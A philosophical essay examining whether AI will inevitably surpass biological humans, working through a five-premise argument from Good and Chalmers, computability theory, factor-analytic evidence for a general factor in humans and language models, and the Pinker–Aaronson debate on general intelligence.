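# Will AI inevitably surpass biological humans in general intelligence? The argument and the ways to resist it

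## The argument and its five premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that require thought when people do them, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. Computers outdid people at single jobs such as arithmetic from the start. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued about whether computers will outdo people at nearly everything a mind can do. Some argue that this is inevitable. Their case combines claims about minds and machines with claims about economics and politics, and a reader may well accept what it implies about minds but reject what it implies about politics.

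Here, AI surpasses humans when it outperforms the most able people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Biological humans are people who think with a brain that is unmodified or modified only biologically. A person with a processor wired into the cortex doesn't count, so even if such people became very intelligent, that would not show that biological humans had kept up with AI.

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

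1. Comparison premise: general cognitive ability is comparable between humans and machines.
2. Equivalence premise: people can build machines that match human general ability.
3. Extension premise: developers can push the methods that reach the human level past it, while biological humans improve little or slowly.
4. Pressure premise: competition for profit and power keeps developers raising AI capability.
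5. No-defeater premise: no defeater will hold for good.

Conclusion: AI will surpass biological humans.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from building more capable AI when they have the capacity to, such as a catastrophe, a shortage or a decision not to build it. The comparison, equivalence and extension premises establish only that people have this capacity. Under the pressure premise, they also have a lasting motive to use it, and the no-defeater premise is that nothing will stop them.

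### From Good to Chalmers

The mathematician Alan Turing drew a similar conclusion in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his view that machine thinking, once started, probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He therefore called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was obedient enough to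 explain how people could control it (fuller quotation on Bookmate).

In this passage, Good describes what would follow if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, but he does not argue that anybody will. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one early, but this was a recommendation rather than a prediction that it would happen.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later gave the prospect the name "singularity", and Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) spread it. Most of the discussion stayed outside universities until the philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning as a formal argument. His aim was to make opponents say exactly which step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three grades of machine:

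- AI, in his narrow use of the term, is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He then argued that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead soon after to AI+, and that AI+ will lead soon after to AI++. "Before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" within decades. He called these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises, and added the words "absent defeaters" to each.

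Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are motivational: people lose interest, or decide against building the machine and stop others from doing so. Others are situational, such as a nuclear war or a lack of resources. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, because counting anything that prevents superintelligence as a defeater would have made his conclusion close to trivial. If no mind can be cleverer than a human one, for example, the extension premise is false, because the capacity to create a cleverer mind never existed. Chalmers admitted that some cases are hard to classify. A shortage of energy might count either as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a reason to deny that anyone had it.

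The five-premise argument keeps Chalmers's equivalence and extension premises but omits amplification. It makes his assumption that intelligence is comparable between systems a separate premise, and it replaces his qualification with two new premises.

### Where critics can resist

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. By his rough count, four considered an intelligence explosion likely, eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. The disagreements are easier to follow when sorted by premise than by author.

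Without the comparison premise, "surpass" has no clear meaning. A critic can deny that intelligence is one thing, or accept that it is one thing in people but deny that the same measure applies to machines. The g factor, a statistical factor that accounts for much of the shared variation in people's scores on different mental tests, is relevant to whether human intelligence is one thing. In his commentary, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the related worry that any measure people devise will be too centred on people. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so a machine's lead on it would matter.

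Under the equivalence premise, machines reach the human level of intelligence. Chalmers supported it with two arguments, one from the possibility of emulating a brain and one from the fact that unguided evolution produced human intelligence. To reject it, a critic has to hold that human thinking involves something engineers cannot reproduce. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), a guide to the first batch of commentaries, lists Susan Greenfield and Francis Heylighen among these critics. Greenfield, a neuroscientist, holds that the brain does not work by computation, and Heylighen holds that intelligence is inseparable from a body's surroundings. In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas had used Gödel's theorem in logic to argue that no machine can match a human mind.

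The extension premise covers the step from AI that matches human intelligence to AI that surpasses it. Chalmers supports it by appealing to what he called an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that its users can easily improve. Biological reproduction regularly produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as he remarked, getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same weakness, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising because engineers can keep refining them, though Awret reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott disputed all three. Another way to resist the argument is to accept that machines will improve but argue that biological humans will improve as fast.

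The pressure premise is about what people will do. Chalmers assumed that someone with a capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will use that capacity. The motivation is supposed to come from competition. Bess (2020) argues in *Plan B for Strong AI* that advanced machines will give their creators immense power, so there will be strong incentives to abandon restraint, and the logic of arms races will be hard to resist. A critic might answer that rivals can reach an agreement, or that the profit is in useful machines of modest ability.

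The pressure premise and the no-defeater premise overlap. Chalmers counts a lack of motivation as a defeater, so anyone who claims that no defeater will hold for good has already claimed that the motivation will last. The two premises are still worth stating separately, because competition is evidence that people will keep wanting more capable AI, but not that they will escape a war or an epidemic. An arms race might even make war more likely.

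### Could, probably will, inevitably will

People often conflate the claims that AI could, probably will, and inevitably will surpass humans. The comparison, equivalence and extension premises are enough to support "could". "Probably" also requires that developers are likely to keep going and that nothing is likely to stop them. "Inevitably" is far more demanding, because every defeater has to fail however events unfold.

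Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs three more centuries to surpass humans, and that each century has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster or prohibition that permanently ends AI research. The chance that research survives all three centuries is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. On these figures, AI will probably surpass humans, but this is not inevitable.

Chalmers concluded that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters. This is a much weaker claim than inevitability, because defeaters could prevent it from ever coming. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but found it "far from obvious that there will be defeaters" of any kind.

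He did not assert the pressure premise either. He discussed competition mainly as a complication for safety, since developers driven by financial, intellectual or military rivalry may ignore constraints on design. In a footnote, he described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the United States military academy. The consensus there was that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. This is suggestive, but one group's reasoning hardly establishes how governments will behave for the rest of history.

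Chalmers was openly undecided about the no-defeater premise. He could not exclude a global war that ends technological progress, and he thought it entirely possible that states would block AI by legal, financial and military means, though he added that "it is not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". Inevitability requires the stronger claim that prevention will fail, and neither Chalmers nor Bess argues for it. Bess would welcome the collective wisdom to keep postponing such machines until somebody can guarantee their safety, but judges from the historical record that people "shouldn't bank on it". This is sound advice for planning, but it doesn't show that people will lack that wisdom.

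Chalmers considers the word "inevitable" in one passage. He notes that a believer might say a single AI+ with a strong desire to create still greater AI would be enough to make an explosion inevitable. He allows that this may be right if such a system comes first, but says other AI+ systems might restrain it if it comes later. Both cases assume that an AI+ already exists, so the scenario cannot help to show that people will build one.

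Chalmers attached loose dates to his steps, but the argument for inevitability has none. Because the no-defeater premise includes the words "for good", a ban that lasted five hundred years and then collapsed would not be a counterexample to the argument, but human extinction before the machines arrived would be. The lack of a deadline makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative, since no amount of waiting could refute it.

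### Why no explosion is needed

Many objections to Good's mechanism are mistaken for objections to the claim that AI will surpass people, because the mechanism is so closely tied to the subject. In Chalmers's grades, the two are separate, since AI surpasses humans at AI+ and an explosion is the further climb to AI++. That climb depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

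He thought that thesis might fail because of diminishing returns. In his example, a machine starts level with the most able human, its successor is 10 per cent more intelligent, the next is 5 per cent more intelligent than that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence never rises much more than 21 per cent above the starting point, so there is no explosion, but every machine after the first is still more intelligent than the most able human.

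McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the step from AI to AI+ does not require unlimited improvement, since "small finite extendibility is enough". The reply seems right, and it applies equally to the extension premise of the five-premise argument. That premise does not require machines to redesign themselves, since human engineers could make all the improvements over decades. *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system gains by using its abilities to build better hardware and algorithms. Those returns bear on how far and how fast improvement would continue after that step.

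One proposal among the commentaries illustrates how AI could surpass humans without an intelligence explosion. Awret reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested people might build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers, to delay an explosion or prevent it permanently. If the plan worked, there would be no explosion, but the nanny itself would already have surpassed humans.

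### Turing machines and what they cannot compute

Much of the resistance to the equivalence premise concerns what computers can do in principle. The standard model for that question is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Turing described in 1936. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, explains that the machine has a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It reads one square at a time, is always in one of a finite number of states, and follows a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one state and one symbol, and specifies what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to go into next. Two rules are enough to print 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever on a blank tape. In state A the machine writes 0, moves right and goes into state B; in state B it writes 1, moves right and returns to state A. Longer tables can do addition, and a universal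 Turing machine can read the table of any other Turing machine from its own tape and carry it out. Nearly every modern computer is in essence a universal machine with a limited tape.

A function pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7. A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input, however much time and tape it uses. As De Mol points out, some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Because the definition sets no limit on time or tape, a function that no Turing machine can compute also can't be computed by any real computer that works as a finite version of one.

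The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. It is the usual example of a problem that no Turing machine can solve. Suppose a Turing machine, H, could solve it. We could then build a second machine, D, that takes the description of any machine and uses H to find out whether that machine halts when given its own description as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H outputs "halts" and halting if H outputs "runs for ever". Suppose D is given its own description. If D halts, H must have output "runs for ever", and if D runs for ever, H must have output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The proof rules out a Turing machine that is correct for every program and input, but a computer can still settle the question for a great many particular programs.

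In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines such rules narrowly. The instructions must be exact and finite in number, give the result in a finite number of steps, be simple enough for a person to follow with pencil and paper, and require no insight or ingenuity. "Computer" was then a clerical job, and Turing was describing what such clerks could do. The thesis links an informal idea to a formal one, and Turing did not think it could be proved mathematically. Logicians accept it largely because several very different definitions of calculation turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

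The physical Church–Turing thesis is a separate and much bolder claim. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each put forward a version in 1985. In the encyclopedia's formulation, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. Whether this is true depends on the laws of physics and is still an open question. In 1981, for instance, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a familiar equation could behave in a way no Turing machine can approximate, but nobody knows whether the starting conditions they used can occur in nature.

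If the physical thesis is true, it supports the equivalence premise, because a brain is a finite physical system and some Turing machine could therefore simulate it as closely as anyone liked, given enough time and memory. The 1936 thesis does not guarantee this, since it covers only work that needs no insight, and critics of AI deny that all human thinking is work of that sort. The equivalence premise could still be true if the physical thesis were false. Chalmers noted that his argument does not require an AI to be an ordinary computer, and engineers might learn to use whatever physical process the brain uses.

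### Judging intelligence by behaviour

The philosopher John Searle conflated the two theses in 1992, when he wrote that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain and that this followed trivially from Church's thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the inference because Church's arguments concerned human calculation and had no bearing on brains. Still, Searle was one of the best-known critics of machine minds, and he accepted that a computer could simulate a brain. His objection was that a perfect emulation might produce all the right outputs and still understand nothing.

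Chalmers thought Searle was mistaken, but he did not need to show it for this argument. He stipulated that intelligence consists entirely of behaviour and behavioural dispositions, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. Dispositions include what the system would do with tasks nobody has yet given it, so a short run of lucky answers does not qualify. On this standard, a machine that outperforms the best mathematicians, lawyers and engineers at their work has surpassed them in those fields, whether or not it is conscious, and Searle could agree. Chalmers adopted the standard because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them.

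Readers who equate intelligence with understanding may feel that the stipulation changes the subject. Chalmers answered them by rerunning the argument with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", so that emulation and evolution become reasons to expect machines with human-level understanding. But that version works only if Searle is wrong. The behavioural version does not depend on that, which is a good reason to prefer it when asking whether AI will surpass people. Someone still has to decide which tasks belong in "nearly all cognitive tasks", and how to compare a machine that is far ahead on most of them with a person who is ahead on a few.

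## The g factor in people and in AI systems

The comparison premise would be easiest to defend if general intelligence were a single quantity that people and machines both have. The main evidence that people have such a quantity comes from a century of mental testing. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same statistical methods to the test scores of language models, which are AI systems trained on large collections of text to predict the next word. In both populations, one factor accounts for much of the variation in scores. Whether this supports the premise depends on what produces the factor in each population and whether the two factors are connected.

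### How psychologists find g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one test of ability tended to do well on others. Psychologists express such tendencies as correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that people's scores on one predict their scores on the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that scores on one don't help predict scores on the other. When a large and varied group takes a set of mental tests, nearly every pair of tests correlates positively. Spearman explained this pattern by proposing that each score combines a general ability (g), an ability specific to that test, and luck.

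Psychologists can't observe g directly, so they estimate it from the correlations between test scores. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, mental rotation and memory for digits, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If we rescale each test so that its variance, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is 1, the four variances add up to 4.

We next find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so that large weights cannot inflate the result. The four tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at one half each. If the tests were unrelated, this sum would have a variance of 1, like any single test. Because the scores rise and fall together, its variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. This sum is the first principal component and accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of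 variance, or 62.5 per cent. The other three components account for 0.5 units each and measure contrasts, such as being better with words than with shapes.

For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance. When the correlations are all 0.5, four tests therefore give 62.5 per cent and ten give 55 per cent. Factor analysis in the strict sense gives different figures because it sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares. In the four-test example, a single factor that correlates at about 0.71 with every test reproduces all the correlations, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. That factor accounts for 50 per cent of the total variance and 100 per cent of the variance that the tests share. Because the figure depends on the number of tests and the method, percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

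*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. In larger data sets, some correlation between tests remains after researchers control for g, which contradicts Spearman's theory that g is all that different tests have in common. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors below g, for abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems and using acquired knowledge.

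### One cause or many

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that makes the tests correlate. The regularity is well established, but the capacity is only a hypothesis to explain it. In the 1910s the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the regularity could arise without such a capacity.

If a mind had 1,000 independent abilities, a person's strength in one would give no clue to their strength in any other. If each test drew at random on half of these abilities, two tests would use about 500 each and share about 250, so their scores would correlate at 250/500, or 0.5. More generally, tests that draw at random on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the abilities correlate at √(p₁p₂). *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) derives this formula from Thomson's assumptions. Four tests that each use half the abilities reproduce the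 worked example, including the first component with 62.5 per cent of the variance, even though no single ability dominates any of the tests.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities start out unrelated, but growth in one helps the others grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn arithmetic from a book. In a simple version, each ability settles at the level it would reach alone plus a contribution from every other ability. The levels they would reach alone are independent and equally variable. If each point of one ability contributes about 0.16 points to each of the others, any two of four abilities end up with a correlation of 0.5. This matches the correlations in the worked example, although the model contains no general capacity.

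The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a sceptic about g, pointed out in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that when all the tests in a set correlate positively, the algebra guarantees a general factor that correlates positively with each of them, whatever the cause. He simulated 1,000 people taking 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor described 48 per cent of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, the average share was 29 per cent.

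Shalizi allows that a single cause may exist, and argues only that a large first factor is not evidence for one. He also admits that Thomson's model makes g look too strong, since results from real intelligence tests fail the single-factor check. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats the problem as underdetermination, meaning that the same data fit more than one account of their causes.

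Shalizi also charged that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to. Dalliard (2013), in a pseudonymous defence of g called *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, responds with sets of tests that correlate even though their designers rejected or ignored g. In one study, twins who had grown up apart and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three separate sets, and all 861 correlations were positive. The psychologist J. P. Guilford had reported that up to a quarter of his correlations were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the whole population, and this makes correlations smaller. When a later researcher corrected for it, all of the correlations became positive. These examples seem to me enough to refute the charge.

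Another of Dalliard's arguments is weaker. The general factors from the three sets of tests in the twin study were statistically indistinguishable, and Dalliard holds that on Thomson's view they should have differed. But many small causes, sampled widely enough, also produce nearly the same g each time. If two sets have 14 tests each, and every test draws on a random half of the same abilities, then all the tests correlate at 0.5 and total scores on the two sets correlate at 0.93.

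Tredoux objects to Thomson's model because each of its abilities can contribute to any test. On Tredoux's reading, these abilities are just general ability cut into pieces, so the model assumes what it was supposed to explain. That may be fair, but one large cause and a thousand small ones still differ in practice. Strengthening a single shared capacity would raise every score, while independent capacities would have to be improved one by one. This difference matters for machines because engineers can try to change the causes.

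### The same analysis on language models

Studies of AI use language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor. It did not fit the scores well by itself, so they added one narrower factor covering knowledge, reading and writing. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the changing population of AI systems.

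In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had a more practical aim. Their observational scaling laws reduce a model's benchmark scores to a few principal components, which are used to predict how the model will do on other tasks. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns applied this method to a much larger set of models and found that the first component always accounted for at least 73 per cent of the variance. Kearns also ran a conventional factor analysis on the same scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes another factor analysis, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer examined a small set of leading models. The results compare as follows.

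| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance | 1 |

Two other analyses give figures lower in the range. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70 per cent of the variance, and up to three stand out from random noise. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half, and a second is borderline significant. The studies all find one large factor but differ on how many smaller ones there are. The number of models can also be misleading.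 Kearns's 4,395 models belong to only 64 architectures, so many are closely related.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of α(C − D). The score is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100 per cent as capability rises above difficulty and 0 per cent as it falls below. Because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare even two models that have no benchmark in common. The paper fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI says the index now combines 41 benchmarks.

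The method assumes a general factor, so the index does not independently show that one exists. Ho and colleagues write that it "is of course not the case" that a single number captures a model's capabilities, and that they made this assumption for simplicity. Its fit to the data is still informative. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on average.

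### General ability, or size and date

Shalizi illustrates factor analysis with cars. Among car models, the leading factor rises with price, engine size, weight and most other features, and basically measures how big the car is. Kearns suspects that the leading factor in language models also basically measures size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and larger models tend to do better on most tasks.

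In Kearns's data, size accounts for 47 per cent of the variation in the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from every test, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share of the total variance fell from 62 to 49 per cent. Size is therefore part of what the factor measures, but most of the common variation remains after its effect is removed.

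Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. In his preferred model, which includes size and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor splits into two, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But a version with the curve and without size splits almost identically, into 41 and 37 per cent. The split seems to come from the curve, so it is poor evidence about size. It does show that the number of factors depends on how the researcher scales the scores.

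Even a perfect match between the g factor and model size would be hard to interpret. If larger models do better because size makes them more capable, controlling for size also removes some of the differences in ability. Tredoux notes that brain size correlates with intelligence at about 0.4 in human adults, but that is no reason to think that intelligence tests measure only brain size.

Training computation raises the same issue. Ho and colleagues find that capability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. They also estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. If it is roughly right, the index reflects better methods as well as more computation.

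Release date can also create a general factor. Developers build later models to be better at everything, so any sample that spans several years will show positive correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a typical correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories such as mathematics and coding, but warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures. Guilford's students were unusually alike, whereas a sample that runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2025 has the opposite problem of being unusually varied.

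Krakauer corrected for this by removing the time trend from each of his five benchmarks. The first component then explained 77 per cent of the variance, down from 90, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. The formula from the worked example also gives 77 per cent for five tests that correlate at 0.71. Progress over time therefore explains some, but not all, of the general factor.

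The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 77 per cent among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to specialisation by AI companies. But each figure is based on seven models, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. He also sees hints of a second factor after September 2024, but accepts that the four models from that period are too few for a test.

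Once Krakauer removes the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, which he interprets as a trade-off between skills. Much of this pattern follows from the calculation itself. The general component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to nearly zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. Five equally variable remainders that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The correlations that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code, which suggests narrower abilities beneath the general one.

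Shared training data is harder to rule out. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers tune them to benchmarks they already know. Both practices could make scores rise together without giving models an ability that carries over to unfamiliar work. Neither he nor Kearns varied the training data, so their analyses can't separate the two explanations. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor is closer to achievement than to intelligence, and found little evidence of reasoning that doesn't depend on acquired knowledge.

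Epoch AI restates the dispute between Spearman and Thomson for machines. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. The borderline second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models are strong at long autonomous tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding.

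AI could surpass people in either world, but by different routes. In the contingent world, Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue only while developers can afford to pay for each gain separately. The argument would then depend more on the pressure premise.

### Why neither factor gives a common scale

Even if both factors reflect a single cause, it would not follow that a person and a model have different amounts of the same thing, because factor analysis deals only with differences within a group. Nearly everyone can recognise a chair or follow a simple story, so these abilities barely affect g, however much they separate people from other animals. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's observation that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform. A task on which everybody scores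 zero, such as working out a stranger's face from a recording of their voice, would add nothing to g either. Likewise, once every leading model gets nearly all the answers on a benchmark right, the benchmark no longer contributes to the factor, even if the skill it tests is important.

Factor scores are also relative to the group. Researchers usually measure them from the group's average, in units of its spread. If a person and a model both score +2, each is far above the average for their own group, but the scores don't show which of them is more able.

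The correlations between tests within each group don't determine how to weight the tests when comparing the groups. Suppose a vocabulary test and a puzzle test correlate at 0.5 among both people and models. People average 40 on vocabulary and 90 on puzzles, while models average 90 on vocabulary and 40 on puzzles. Each group has a general factor, and the two factors have identical statistics. If the tests count equally, the groups tie at 130. People are ahead if puzzles count for more, and models are ahead if vocabulary does.

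Putting people and AI systems on a common scale requires tests that measure the same ability in the same way in both, so that a person and a model with equal ability have equal expected scores on every test. Shalizi raises this requirement for comparisons between groups of people. Researchers making those comparisons often check only whether a test predicts other outcomes equally well in both groups, but a test can pass that check and still be biased.

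A single capability number cannot fit the scores of both people and language models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, added human test-takers to an index like Epoch's. Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of a benchmark called ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. In Epoch's formula, a higher score on any benchmark requires a higher capability, so the puzzles would put people's capability above these models' and the science questions would put it below.

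The lab had left eight benchmarks that people find easy out of its one-number index. It then replaced the index with four scores, one for each kind of skill. People lead on some of these and models on others. The data are sparse, with scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

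Even a scale that ranked people and models correctly would have arbitrary units. In Ho and colleagues' method, the predictions stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty score, or if all the scores are doubled and the slopes are halved. The paper sets zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, but this does not make GPT-5 66 per cent more capable, because a different zero would give a different percentage. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that an IQ increase from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. "Twice as intelligent as a human" therefore has no fixed meaning on these scales. Comparisons on a single task avoid this problem because a person and a model can answer the same questions under the same rules.

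## Whether "smarter than humans" needs a single scale

A chess match between a person and a program can show which plays better without a theory of intelligence. The comparison premise could rest on many such results, one for each kind of task, without an overall score. Some critics think "smarter than humans" is supposed to mean more than this. Others accept the comparisons but doubt that any machine will outperform humans on all the tasks.

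### Pinker, Aaronson and the sped-up Einstein

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is a blog post containing an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, which sets out the case against general intelligence, and a reply by Scott Aaronson. Aaronson is a computer scientist who was then about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI.

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He inferred that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that the future will bring better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence. The example doesn't seem to establish this. The best strategy depends on the goal,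 but the ability to find good strategies may not, since a coach who can work out how to win can usually work out how to lose.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and offered an example instead. He described a program that simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and runs a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others joined it, and each could work with thousands of copies of itself, they would soon do most of the important thinking on earth. If that counts as superintelligence, he argued, whether anyone can build it is a question for engineers, not philosophers.

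Pinker replied that Einstein was unexceptional in many fields. In the early 1950s, Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind, and Pinker argued that a machine that produced such advice in seconds would hardly be superintelligent. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would make little difference, and faster thinking would not speed up experiments.

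The point about searching fails, as Aaronson noticed, because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. The point about experiments is sound, but waiting for results slows science done by humans too. Einstein's weakness in politics matters less once the simulated group includes people with other strengths.

Chalmers would not have accepted the example as it stands, because he assumed that extra speed alone does not make a system more intelligent. But if intelligence is defined by performance, a physicist who does a thousand years' work in one year has outperformed the others. Under that definition, the example is a case of machines surpassing people that we can recognize without a scale. It assumes that a computer can simulate a brain, which falls under the equivalence premise.

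The following month, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* summarised a challenge from Sarah Constantin to Pinker, who had publicly defended the g factor. Constantin asked why g, if it measures something real in people, would stop making sense somewhat beyond the highest level that any person has reached.

Pinker answered that g describes differences among people within the narrow range they occupy. He compared it to the total score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers also tend to be better fencers, but this correlation doesn't explain how bodies work or how to build a superathlete. He added that if superintelligence meant extremely high scores on IQ tests, it had existed since the 1970s, when short programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. He was right that g cannot support the argument Constantin based on it, since it may not reflect any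 single cause. But the pentathlon also suggests a way around the problem, because an athlete who beats the champion in all five events outscores the champion under any sensible formula.

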